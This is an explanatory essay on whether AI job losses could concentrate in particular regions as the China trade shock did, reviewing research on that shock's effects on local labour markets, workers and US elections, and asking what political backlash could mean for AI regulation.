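# Regional concentration of AI job displacement and its political effects on AI governance

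## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence can already do some office work, and office workers such as programmers, analysts and clerks are concentrated in certain counties. If AI takes jobs, the losses may therefore be concentrated too. The usual precedent is the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into rich countries from the 1990s to about 2010, which was steepest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) traces its effects on factory towns and American politics. The hypothesis is that AI could affect office workers in a similar way, and that the political reaction would change how governments regulate AI and who supports its development. Most of the evidence on both parts of this hypothesis concerns American places, elections and laws.

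### The chain

Spelled out, the hypothesis has seven links:

1. AI exposure is uneven across places.
2. The exposed places lose jobs.
3. Recovery there is slow.
4. People blame AI for the losses.
5. Votes shift.
6. Legislators respond.
7. The rules and coalitions around the most advanced AI change.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Employers may find that AI makes exposed workers more productive, and keep them all. Workers who lose a job may find another within months. People may blame their managers, interest rates or foreign competition for layoffs that AI caused, or blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey study of Americans and Canadians, treats public perception as a separate link, arguing that politicians' ability to mobilise voters over AI depends on who the public believes is winning and losing from it. Angry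 voters may split between the parties and cancel each other out. Legislators may hold hearings and pass nothing, or pass a retraining scheme that changes nothing for AI companies.

A long chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each of the seven links had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 21% of the time. The 80% is invented, and the real links are probably correlated, since severe enough job losses would make blame, lost elections and new laws all more likely.

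A political reaction against AI can also arise without job losses. Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, quotes Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, predicting that the threat of job loss alone could push suburban voters into action. People also have worries about AI besides jobs. Huang (2026), in *The China Shock in the AI Era*, lists the safety of powerful systems, surveillance, misinformation, the electricity and water that data centres use, and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reported that opposition to data centres was already gathering momentum in November 2026, while economists at Goldman Sachs thought a wave of AI layoffs had yet to arrive. A political reaction against AI is therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that anyone has lost a job to AI.

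The political half of the chain may not need concentrated losses. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that job loss could come to dominate AI politics because voters notice it, care about it, and have heard politicians promise for generations to protect jobs. His argument depends on losses being spread across regions, so that most people know somebody who lost work to AI. If losses fall on one region, the rest of the country can ignore them. Concentration deepens the economic damage in a few places, but it strengthens the political response only if a few badly hurt districts influence a national legislature more than many slightly hurt ones would.

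### Displacement, exposure and place

Displacement means the loss of jobs or hiring because machines or foreign producers now do the work. The definition includes hiring because a consultancy that keeps its staff but stops recruiting graduates has displaced people who never appear in a count of layoffs.

AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of a place's work, that AI could do or that people already use it to do. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, estimates what AI could do, using a measure that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024. That measure counts a task as exposed if AI, perhaps with some additional software, could cut the time it takes by at least half, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) instead uses records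 of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It gives uses in which Claude completes a task with little human input twice the weight of uses in which a person works on the task with Claude.

Researchers calculate a place's exposure by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of local workers in each. Suppose office jobs score 50% and all other jobs 10%. A county with 30% of its workers in offices then has an exposure of 22%, and a county with 10% in offices has an exposure of 14%. The entire difference comes from the mix of jobs. The method assumes that a paralegal in Ohio does the same tasks as one in Manhattan, which simplifies the calculation but is only roughly true.

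Exposure does not by itself mean job loss. For example, AI might halve the hours an accountant needs for a tax return, and the price might fall as a result. If customers then order twice as many returns, the firm needs as many hours of work as before, but if they order only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. EIG adds that nobody knows what share of exposed tasks puts a job at risk, since an employer may combine the remaining tasks into a different job. Muro and colleagues similarly warn that their county scores imply neither imminent job losses nor any change in how people vote.

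The "place" in most of this research is a commuting zone, a group of US counties within which most people both live and work. Counties alone make poor units, because a plant closure in one county can put people out of work in the next. The Department of Agriculture's research service devised the zones in the 1980s, and the USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* sets out the current recipe. For any two counties, add up the people who commute between them in either direction and divide by the smaller of the two resident workforces:

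*flow between A and B = (commuters from A to B + commuters from B to A) ÷ smaller workforce*

If 1,500 people commute from a county of 10,000 workers to a larger neighbour, and 500 commute the other way, the flow between the two counties is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 0.2. A clustering program joins the most closely tied counties first, then keeps merging groups until the average flow between those that remain falls to about 0.023. The preliminary 2020 version of these commuting zones sorts 3,222 counties and similar units into 592 zones.

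Most of the results are sensible, but a few are absurd. That preliminary version puts San Diego in a zone with three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car. The service says it will refine the method. A more general problem for political research is that commuting zones do not follow the borders of electoral districts, so anyone connecting job losses with votes has to match the two sets of boundaries.

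### Why concentration matters

If AI eliminated 1.5 million jobs in a country with 150 million workers and the losses were spread evenly, every place would lose 1% of its jobs. If the losses all fell on places with a tenth of the workers (15 million), those places would lose 10% of their jobs and everywhere else would lose none. National employment would fall by the same amount in both cases, so the national figure would not show whether the losses were concentrated.

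Labour markets are used to losses of the smaller size. Even outside recessions, layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs a year, by EIG's count, and unemployment stays low because other employers are hiring. Set against that turnover, an even loss of 1.5 million adds about 5% to the number of people who need a new job. Now suppose that ordinary turnover is proportional to the workforce. The places that hold a tenth of the workers would normally see 3 million job losses a year, and the same 1.5 million adds 50%. (The comparison is a little kind to the even case: employers create new jobs to match most ordinary losses, and nothing guarantees that they will do so for these.)

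The number of openings can also fall as jobs are lost. A town of 20,000 workers loses 200 jobs in the even case and 2,000 in the concentrated case. If each person who loses a job spends $10,000 a year less in local shops, restaurants and garages, those businesses lose $2 million of trade a year in the even case and $20 million in the concentrated one. Some will then lay off workers when the town most needs them to hire. The standard remedies are for people to move to places with more work, or for lower wages and empty premises to attract new employers. Both take time, and moving is hard for someone who can't sell their house.

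The speed of job losses matters as well as their location. Spread over ten years, the concentrated loss comes to about 1% of the affected places' original jobs each year. That is still a heavy burden, but retirements and new firms may absorb some of it. A fast, evenly spread shock could be harder to absorb than a slow, concentrated one.

When unemployment rises across a whole country, the central bank can cut interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages people and firms to spend. The San Francisco Fed's *Why do not the goals of the Federal Reserve include helping…* (2003) calls monetary policy a "blunt instrument" that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cannot use to help a single region. Credit markets are national, so the Fed cannot send cheaper credit to one state. Some state is also nearly always in trouble, so a central bank that responded each time would overstimulate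 the rest of the country and push up inflation. The San Francisco Bay Area, for example, kept losing jobs rapidly after the dot-com bust, for at least 16 months beyond the end of the national recession.

Central banks may struggle to treat even a large, widespread AI shock, though EIG argues that they could. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, Cook (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, points out that if AI raises productivity, output can stay strong while unemployment climbs. Weak spending is then not the cause of the unemployment, and cheaper credit may raise prices without bringing the jobs back. Cook thinks education and workforce policy may be better suited to the problem. For regional slumps, a 1994 letter from the San Francisco Fed recommended fiscal policy, meaning taxes and public spending, which a government can direct to a particular place.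 But fiscal help usually needs a vote in a legislature, so how fast a place recovers depends partly on politics.

Economists and commentators disagree about which case AI will resemble. Chakravorti expects a "wired belt" of displaced knowledge workers to succeed the Rust Belt (Angelo, 2026, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo also expects the China shock to repeat, but he thinks it will create more jobs than it destroys (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*). EIG considers AI's effects too dispersed, and the workers it is likely to displace too adaptable, for a repeat. David Autor, one of the economists behind the phrase "China shock", told Gardels in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* that there is "no clerical capital of America".

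### Backlash and the policies it could produce

Backlash here means organised or electoral opposition to AI, to the companies that build it or to its infrastructure. Joining a campaign against a data centre counts, as does voting out a politician who welcomed one, but telling a pollster that AI is worrying does not.

Political feedback is the wider loop, in which AI's effects change politics and politics then changes how people develop or use AI. Political reaction can prevent some of the effects people expect from AI. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* describes a scenario in which voters, furious at being shut out of a booming economy, may stop the boom from arriving. Fear of job losses would then prevent some of those losses, which will make the hypothesis hard to test.

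Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It is a narrower category than the AI that displaces workers. A bank can replace clerks with a cheap, older, non-frontier model, and a law aimed at the leading developers would not affect that decision. How much a jobs backlash affects frontier AI therefore depends heavily on which of three main kinds of policy it produces.

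**Frontier safety rules** are laws or standards on testing, reporting and controlling severe risks, such as a model that helps someone break into secure software or engineer a virus. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire proposes letting the government test advanced models before deployment, much as it does pharmaceuticals. Such rules protect jobs only if they happen to delay a release, so a laid-off bookkeeper has no particular reason to ask for them.

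**Labour measures** address the effects on work directly. Brookings, a Washington think tank, sorts them into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence what employers and workers choose, "buffers" that strengthen the safety net, and "shifts" that rethink the working week or who shares in the wealth from AI. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, reviews the main proposals and finds none that a mainstream politician would readily introduce now. Universal basic income pays people's bills but leaves them with little bargaining power, and in 2020 most Americans opposed it. Legal barriers to using AI might slow displacement for a while, until competitors without them pulled ahead. Leicht worries that politicians who feel pressure to act, and have no good proposal, will adopt a bad one.

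**Limits on infrastructure** include moratoria on data centres, zoning restrictions, and refusals of permits or power connections. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national halt to data-centre construction until strong regulation is in place. These limits appeal to politicians partly because they are easy to impose, since a government that has been speeding up permits and power supply can stop doing so. But they are poorly suited to preventing displacement in any one place. If a county turns away a data centre, its employers can still rent AI that runs on computers in another state. Only limits that cover enough of the country to make computing scarce would slow the technology, and they would slow medical research as well as customer-service bots.

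The three kinds could also compete with one another. McGuire wants safety testing and support for displaced workers to advance together, and expects public anger to grow if they do not. Leicht thinks jobs could crowd out other subjects, making it hard to get attention for proposals on catastrophic risk unless their advocates can say how the proposals would help employment. He also expects the argument to strain existing alliances. Safety advocates would have to decide whether to side with threatened workers, and economic populists on the right would fall out with the technology executives who have backed the same president.

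## What import competition did to local labour markets

Between 1991 and 2007, annual American imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion in constant dollars, while exports to China reached only $57 billion. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared commuting zones that made the goods China had begun to export with zones that made other things. Factory employment fell further where local firms competed with Chinese ones, and other local industries did not quickly make up the loss. Many economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to do American workers only modest harm, because those who lost factory jobs would find work in other industries or towns and the damage would be spread thinly across the country.

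### Measuring a place's exposure

Customs records show which goods entered the country, but not which American towns used to make them. A sofa unloaded in Los Angeles may compete with one from a factory in North Carolina. Autor and colleagues therefore assigned the growth in imports to places according to where Americans produced the same goods:

*ΔIPWᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ ÷ Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ ÷ Lᵢ)*

- ΔIPWᵢ is the growth in Chinese import exposure per worker in commuting zone i over some period.
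- Lᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j at the start of the period.
- Lⱼ is the number of people in the whole country who work in industry j.
- ΔMⱼ is the growth in US imports from China of the goods that industry j makes, in dollars.
- Lᵢ is the total number of workers in zone i.
- Σⱼ means that the results for all the industries (397 in manufacturing) are added up.

Suppose a zone has 50,000 workers, of whom 2,000 make furniture. If the country has 500,000 furniture workers, the zone has 0.4% of them. When furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, the formula assigns the zone 0.4% of that growth, or $40 million, which is $800 per worker in the zone. If the same 2,000 people had worked in an industry of equal size where imports grew by only $1 billion, the zone's exposure would have been $80 per worker.

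A place's exposure therefore depends more on what it makes than on how many factories it has. The share of local workers in manufacturing explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. The main estimates hold that share constant, so in effect they compare a furniture town with a town that has the same share of factory workers but makes something China did not export. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose and Providence had the highest exposure, and Washington, New Orleans and Orlando the lowest.

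### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports also rise when Americans want more of something. In a housing boom people buy more Chinese furniture and more American furniture, so imports and factory jobs grow together, and a simple comparison makes imports look less harmful than they are. To remove this effect, Autor and colleagues built a second version of the formula that replaces US imports from China with those of eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture makers become cheaper or better, they should sell more in Denmark and Japan as well as in the United States, whereas a rise in demand only among Americans should not affect Danish purchases. The second version also uses each zone's employment ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of Chinese competition.

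Economists call such a substitute an instrumental variable. It should affect the cause under study (here, exposure to Chinese imports) and have no other connection with the outcome. The analysis uses only the part of each zone's exposure that the instrument predicts. The instrument predicts exposure well, since each extra $1,000 of predicted exposure per worker went with about $815 of actual exposure. In the simple comparison, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowers the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.60 points when the instrument is used. Errors in measuring local employment explain about a quarter of the gap between these estimates, and American demand explains the rest.

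The instrument would be invalid if demand rose and fell together across rich countries. This is a reasonable worry because many of them had housing booms in the 2000s and all of them were buying mobile phones. Leaving out steel, flat glass and cement barely changed the estimate, and leaving out computers raised it to 0.68.

Automation, or some other technology common to rich countries, could also have weakened the same industries in all of them and let Chinese goods in. This explanation is harder to dismiss, and Autor and colleagues admit that they cannot rule it out. Their evidence against it is circumstantial. Productivity in Chinese manufacturing grew by about 8% a year between 1998 and 2007, twice the American rate, while China was dismantling central planning and gaining access to foreign markets. These changes make it seem unlikely that a cause inside the rich countries explains most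 of the surge in imports.

### What a shift-share design needs

The method is a shift-share design, which estimates local effects by combining national changes in each industry (the shifts) with each place's earlier mix of jobs (the shares). Its estimates are valid if either the shifts or the shares are unrelated to everything else that affected local employment.

The shares meet this condition only if furniture towns and aircraft towns would have followed the same path without Chinese imports. That is a strong assumption, because such towns differ in wages, schooling and region. The condition on the shifts allows towns to differ, but it requires that, across many industries, those where Chinese imports grew fastest were not also those that some other force was shrinking. *Places versus people*, a book chapter by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) that follows the effects to 2019, relies on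 the shifts because the timing and size of the import surge varied so much between industries.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Chinese competition, but researchers can check what happened before it. If the method works, the zones that later faced the most competition should not already have been losing factory jobs faster than other zones. They did better than other zones in the 1970s and slightly worse in the 1980s, though Autor and colleagues could not distinguish the 1980s difference from zero.

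Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, finds a weakness in more elaborate versions of this check. Researchers often compare only similar places, such as those with the same share of workers in manufacturing in 1990. Suppose two zones both had a 20% share in 1990, but one had fallen from 26% in 1975 and the other from 22%. Matching them on the 1990 share selects them partly by what happened to them in the 1980s, which distorts any test of how they were doing in that decade. When Arora uses the zones' 1975 characteristics, the most recent earlier trend has a slope of 0.12. With 1990 characteristics, the slope falls to −0.02 and the trend seems to vanish. The original check on the 1970s and 1980s avoids this problem because it made no such adjustment. But the preferred estimate of job losses does adjust for local characteristics, so the original check does not test quite the same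 specification.

The design also assumes that import competition in one commuting zone does not affect the others. But a closed factory may have bought parts from the next zone, and laid-off workers may look for jobs there. *Heterogeneous Effects of Endogenous Treatments with Interference and Spillovers* (2025) describes such spillovers as likely. The estimate understates the damage if a neighbouring zone used for comparison also suffers, and overstates it if that neighbour picks up business the exposed zone loses.

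### Counting the lost jobs

Autor and colleagues estimate that between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about 4.5% more of its manufacturing workers than a zone at the 25th percentile. The share of its working-age population in employment fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and its average weekly earnings fell by 0.8% more.

"The China Syndrome" calculates a national total by multiplying the effect per $1,000 of imports per worker (0.596 points) by the growth in imports per worker from 2000 to 2007 ($1,839). The result is a fall of 1.10 percentage points in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, or about 2 million jobs. The paper estimates that only 48% of the variation in exposure came from Chinese supply, and so reduces the total to 982,000 jobs, about 26% of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to population. The same calculation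 for 1990 to 2000 gives 548,000 jobs.

In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues estimate that the China shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007, and they attribute about a quarter of the period's decline in manufacturing employment to it. These two figures are hard to reconcile. In the 2013 paper, the whole decline is 2.00 percentage points of the working-age population, or about 3.7 million jobs. A quarter of that is a little under 1 million, while 2 million is more than half. It appears that the one-quarter estimate is based only on the Chinese imports explained by Chinese supply, and the 2 million estimate on all Chinese imports.

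Scott Winship reviews other totals in *You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. A 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and one other economist covered a longer period and divided the growth in imports by the size of the American market for each good, instead of by the number of workers who made it. The estimated effect on local manufacturing nearly tripled. When the study compared industries rather than places, the total was less than half as large.

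| Period | Manufacturing jobs lost | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | 1.53 million | Compares places; counts supply-driven imports only (Autor and colleagues) |
| 2000–2007 | 982,000 | The same method, later years only |
| 2000–2007 | About 2 million | The same method, counting all the growth in imports |
| 2000–2007 | 1.5 to 2 million | Range in the 2025 essay (Autor and colleagues) |
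| 1999–2011 | 2.35 million | Compares places; imports relative to market size (AEI, on the 2016 study) |
| 1999–2011 | 985,000 | Compares industries; same study |

The figure "about 1.5 million" can therefore refer to either the supply-driven loss over 17 years or the low end of the range for seven years.

*Places versus people* also measures imports against market size, and it reports effects per standard deviation of exposure, a measure of how far a typical zone lies from the average. A zone one standard deviation above the average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8% of its initial working-age population by 2010, and 1.4% by 2019. Only 10.6% of working-age adults had factory jobs initially, so the later figure amounts to about one manufacturing worker in seven. According to Autor and colleagues, more than a third of the country's manufacturing workers faced a shock at least that large.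 Over 90% of the losses came from the most exposed third of manufacturing, which includes clothing, textiles, furniture, toys and electronics.

American job losses were among the most severe. Researchers have found that exposed regions in Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Britain, Italy and Australia also lost manufacturing jobs. But as Autor and colleagues recount, Germany and Switzerland lost fewer because they sold much more to China, and Japanese regions that specialised in the affected industries gained jobs, helped by cheap Chinese components. Only Britain, where exports also grew little, lost jobs on the American scale.

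### Slow adjustment

Economists had expected workers to move to other places or industries. To test this, Autor and colleagues followed individuals from 2000 to 2019 through employment records covering 43 states. The records let them study places and people separately, which most earlier work could not do. The distinction matters because a town can regain all its jobs while the people who lost the old ones remain out of work.

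Places exposed to import competition did badly for about a decade. By 2010, employment outside manufacturing had risen by 0.5 points for each standard deviation of exposure, enough to replace about 60% of the factory jobs lost. Other employers had replaced all the lost jobs by 2013, and by 2019 they had added 3.5 points against a factory loss of 1.4. Employment was then 2.1 points higher in the exposed places than in less exposed ones, measured against their population in 2000.

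Most of the new jobs went to people who had been under 18 or not employed in 2000. The younger group, many of them US-born Hispanics, added 2.4 points to employment outside manufacturing. The adults added another 1.0 point across all industries, largely because immigrants were taking their first American jobs. Fewer young white workers entered employment in these places than in less exposed ones. Women accounted for roughly three-quarters of the net growth.

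Health care, schools, shops and restaurants did most of the hiring. Autor and colleagues tentatively suggest that former factory workers stayed put and retired, and that their federal pensions and health insurance brought in money that paid for local services. They add that cheap rents and empty commercial buildings may also have attracted employers. The new jobs paid less than the old ones. Over 80% of the lost factory jobs had been in the top two-thirds of the national earnings distribution, while 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third and only 6% in the top third.

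The share of working-age people with a job did not recover in the same way. It was 1.4 percentage points lower in exposed places by 2010 and still about 1 point lower in 2019. The employment rate can fall even as jobs are added if the working-age population grows faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age adults, and 70,000 of them have jobs. It then gains 2,100 jobs while its working-age population grows by 5%, which is close to the main estimate for one standard deviation of exposure. Now 72,100 out of 105,000 adults have jobs, and the employment rate has fallen from 70% to 68.7%. The 2019 gap is less certain than the 2010 one because Autor and colleagues cannot statistically distinguish it from zero.

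Workers in exposed places became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone. Within two years of the shock, the outflow had fallen by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the working-age population, and in 2019 it was still 0.3 points lower. Migration still reduced employment in these places, but only because arrivals fell by more than departures. White workers account for the drop in departures, while Black, Hispanic and Asian workers, taken together, became more likely to leave.

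Autor and colleagues list several possible reasons why people stayed. They may have lacked the money to move, relied on family nearby, or found that their benefits bought more in a town where rents had fallen. The places where a furniture worker would look for a job may also have been losing furniture jobs. The data do not show which reason mattered most, but the last reason would be especially important for a shock that hit one kind of work everywhere at once.

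The net flow of workers from manufacturing into other local industries was only 0.2 points, about 14% of the fall in factory employment. Factories shrank mainly because they stopped taking on young people, which accounts for 56% of the decline between 2000 and 2019. A study that counted only layoffs would therefore have missed more than half of the displacement. The flow into other local industries looks more important when measured among the workers themselves. For each standard deviation of exposure, about 25 more of every 1,000 people who worked in manufacturing in 2000 ended up in another local industry, about 16 fewer took jobs in other zones, and 12 fewer kept a factory job in the same zone.

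Government support mostly came through programmes that were not designed for workers displaced by imports. Autor and colleagues found that in exposed places, federal disability payments per head rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal scheme for these workers. Disability benefits usually last until retirement or death, so for many recipients, claiming them meant leaving work permanently.

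### Outcomes by earlier wage

How well manufacturing workers fared depended on their earlier earnings. In *Places versus people*, Autor and colleagues group those employed in 2000 by third of the national earnings distribution and compare each group with similar workers in places less exposed to import competition.

Employment fell sharply among workers who started in the bottom third by pay, mainly because fewer of them moved up into jobs in the top third. Factory work had been one of the better ways for low-paid workers to reach a good wage, and it became less available.

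People in the middle third also lost employment, and more of them fell into the bottom third. Fewer rose into the top third, and this drop was mostly among people who had kept a manufacturing job in the same zone. They missed out on promotions and pay rises, losses that would not show up in any count of the unemployed.

Workers in the top third of earners nationally fell somewhat behind in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019 by regaining well-paid work. They made up 46% of manufacturing workers in 2000. A shock to well-paid workers may therefore do less lasting harm than one to poorly paid workers, even if both groups lose jobs at first. But the shock in this study left most other well-paid work intact, and high earners still took more than ten years to recover.

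### Relative effects and national totals

The method measures only relative effects, meaning differences between more and less exposed places. Suppose that Chinese imports reduced factory jobs by 5% in a more exposed zone and by 1% in a less exposed one. The difference is 4 percentage points. It would also be 4 points if imports had left factory jobs unchanged in the first zone and increased them by 4% in the second. The country loses jobs in the first case and gains them in the second, but the measured difference is the same.

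Winship argues that readers, encouraged by some of the original papers, have mistaken the relative effect for a national one. Imports could have created manufacturing jobs that the method cannot detect. Cheap Chinese components cut costs for American manufacturers, and cheap consumer goods left households with more to spend on other things. If these gains were equal across zones, they would cancel out of the comparison.

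In the 2013 paper, Autor and colleagues say their national totals assume that imports reduced the absolute number of factory jobs. They defend this assumption by pointing to the trade deficit. New export jobs might have offset the losses if China had spent its export earnings on American goods, but American exports to China grew far less than imports. *Places versus people* repeats that its estimates are relative. It also responds to a 2019 study by Feenstra, Ma and Xu, which took exports into account and found that the gains may have largely offset the losses. Autor and colleagues find it hard to reconcile a net gain from globalisation with the large overall fall in manufacturing employment. That reply is weak on its own, since automation could have caused the fall while trade softened it. The deficit is a better argument, though it only makes a national loss plausible and doesn't show how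 large it was.

Other researchers have also found smaller local effects. The AEI article lists several:

- Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel refined the statistical method and found an effect 55% smaller than the 2013 estimate.
- Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value that China itself had added to its exports. The implied job loss in a typical comparison fell by 55%.
- Bloom and co-authors used only years with a full economic census, and improved the industry codes. For 1997 to 2007, their estimate was 58% smaller.
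- De Chaisemartin and Lei relaxed some of the method's assumptions. Their results were imprecise, and two out of three were positive.

Winship expects that combining the corrections would shrink the effect further, because most of these studies apply only their own. He may be right, but corrections can overlap, and nobody has yet shown their combined effect. Most of the studies still find that exposed places lost factory jobs relative to others, at roughly half the original rate. A national total that scales up the original rate deserves more suspicion than the local finding.

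Winship also asks what would have happened without the shock. If China had stayed out of world markets, Vietnam might have exported more, or American firms might have automated sooner. He adds that the share of working-age people in manufacturing fell at almost the same proportional rate from 1999 to 2019 (2.0% a year) as in the previous thirty years (1.9%). The point about Vietnam is sound and applies to every estimate in the table. The steady trend is less convincing, because a twenty-year average hides the faster decline from 2000 to 2007. In the figures that Autor and colleagues use, the share fell by about 0.29 percentage points a year in that period, compared with about 0.21 in the 1990s.

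The relative effect is in some ways the more useful number for regional politics because it shows whether some places fell behind others. The evidence that they did is much stronger than the evidence for any national total. Winship criticises how people have used the research, but writes that his critique does not refute it.

### Jobs that moved within firms

Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) raise a different challenge in *The China Shock Revisited*, which uses confidential census data on individual workplaces to trace what happened to firms that cut factory jobs. Many of these firms were expanding in services at the same time. A company might stop making a product in the United States, buy it from China, and hire more people to design and sell it. About 40% of the manufacturing job loss in the study came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity from manufacturing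 to research, management or wholesale trade, so their jobs were counted in a different sector.

Autor and co-authors accept that firms shifted jobs in this way but doubt that factory workers moved into the new jobs. In their records, a worker whose employer changed its main activity would appear to have changed sector, and few workers in exposed places did. They infer that the firms mostly hired other people for the new jobs. If that is right, a workplace could remain in the records while most of its production staff lost their jobs. The inference is indirect, though, and the two research teams measure different things over different years. Bloom's cleanest comparison ends in 2007, while the workers' records run from 2000 to 2019.

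The new service jobs were also in different places from the old factory jobs. Bloom and colleagues find that large cities and much of the West Coast, where more people have degrees, shifted heavily from manufacturing to services, while much of the Midwest and the South did not. They estimate that this difference explains half of the gap in job growth between the two kinds of region from 1997 to 2007. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, about three-quarters of the gains in service jobs came from firms with more than 1,000 employees, and nearly all came from workplaces that paid well for their industry. Silicon Valley was highly exposed to import competition because it made computer hardware, but it added so many well-paid jobs in other industries that *Places versus people* excludes it as an outlier.

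Exposure to imports alone was therefore a poor guide to how a place would fare, because the outcome also depended on what else its people and firms could do. A city with many graduates and head offices could lose its factories and still grow, while a furniture town with equal exposure had few alternatives.

Winship thinks the losses were smaller than people believe, even in the furniture town. He compares two hypothetical zones, each with 200,000 working-age people and 20,000 factory workers. One is more exposed than 90% of zones, and the other is more exposed than only 10%. On the 2013 estimates, the heavily exposed zone would have had about 2,700 fewer factory workers by 2007 than the lightly exposed one, or roughly one in seven. A zone with median exposure would have had only about 900 fewer than the lightly exposed one. Winship doubts that losses of this size could set off a populist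 revolt on their own. But his example stops in 2007, and the loss of factory jobs kept growing for at least another twelve years. It also leaves out voters who kept their jobs but stopped getting ahead.

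## How trade and automation shocks changed votes

The shift in presidential votes differed by only about 1 percentage point between a more and a less exposed American county. This partly supports Scott Winship, who doubted that losing roughly one factory worker in seven could set off a populist revolt. But many contests were close, and the people who won seats in exposed places changed more than the vote totals did. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), which followed television audiences, campaign donations and elections from 2000 to 2016, calls its evidence of a political realignment "strong though not definitive". That seems about right, because most of its estimates point the same way but many are only just statistically significant.

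### Matching job losses to elections

To match commuting zones with congressional districts, Autor and colleagues divided the mainland United States into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one district. Rowan County in North Carolina, for example, was split among three districts and so became three pieces. They assigned each piece the import exposure of its commuting zone (Charlotte, in Rowan's case) and the member of Congress from its district. They then weighted each piece by its share of the district's voting-age population, which gave all 432 districts equal weight.

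District boundaries also change. After the 2010 census, states redrew 425 of the 432 districts, and a redrawn seat can change party even if no voter changes their mind. In the election years that followed a redrawing, about 16% of districts with new boundaries switched party, compared with 4% of the others. Autor and colleagues therefore drop the two-year period in which a state redrew a district and add up the changes in the remaining years. The results for 2002 to 2010 are the cleanest. Those that run to 2016 are noisier and, for nearly every district, leave out any change between 2010 and 2012.

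The study measures exposure with the same shift-share design and eight-country instrument as the earlier work on jobs. Between 2002 and 2010, China's share of the American market, averaged over the industries in a typical zone, rose by 0.71 percentage points. The rise was 0.49 points larger in a district at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. Multiplying each estimate by 0.49 gives the difference between these "more exposed" and "less exposed" districts.

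The study uses records of who gave money to whom to place donors and politicians on a scale from left to right. Donors who support the same candidates receive similar scores. The National Rifle Association and the trial lawyers' association support almost none of the same candidates, so their scores are far apart. A politician's score is the average of their donors' scores, weighted by how much each donor gave.

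### What changed in exposed districts

| Outcome | Period | More exposed minus less exposed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
| Donations from the most liberal third of donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 5 to 65 |
| Donations from the middle third | 2002–2010 | +12% | −7 to 30 |
| Donations from the most conservative third | 2002–2010 | +23% | −4 to 49 |
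| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points | −6 to 5 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–2010 | +12 points | 0 to 23 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 points | 0 to 2 |

(The presidential row compares counties, where the gap in exposure is 0.58 points. The ranges come from the published standard errors.)

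Fox's five-point gain in audience share involved few households. At a given moment of prime time, only 2% to 4% of households with a television were watching any of the three cable news networks, so five points of that audience is one or two households in a thousand. Total viewing of cable news did not respond to imports, so either viewers switched channels or different people tuned in. The gain was concentrated among non-Hispanic white households. It is more useful as a sign of changing tastes than as a likely cause of changed votes.

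Donations from both liberal and conservative donors grew, which Autor and colleagues interpret as polarisation. I put less weight than they do on the contrast with moderate donors, because the uncertainty ranges for the three groups overlap heavily. By 2016 the increase had reached 55% for liberal donors, while the increase for conservative donors was 26% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

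The more consequential finding is that, over the whole period, the more exposed district became 13 percentage points more likely to elect a conservative Republican. Moderate Democrats accounted for about half of the corresponding loss by 2010 and 86% by 2016. Until 2008, exposed districts were no more likely than others to elect a Republican. The gap opened in 2010, when the Tea Party movement brought many conservatives into Congress, and it was still there in 2016. A different measure of ideology, based on votes in Congress, gives a slightly larger gain for conservatives up to 2010, so the result does not depend on the donor scores.

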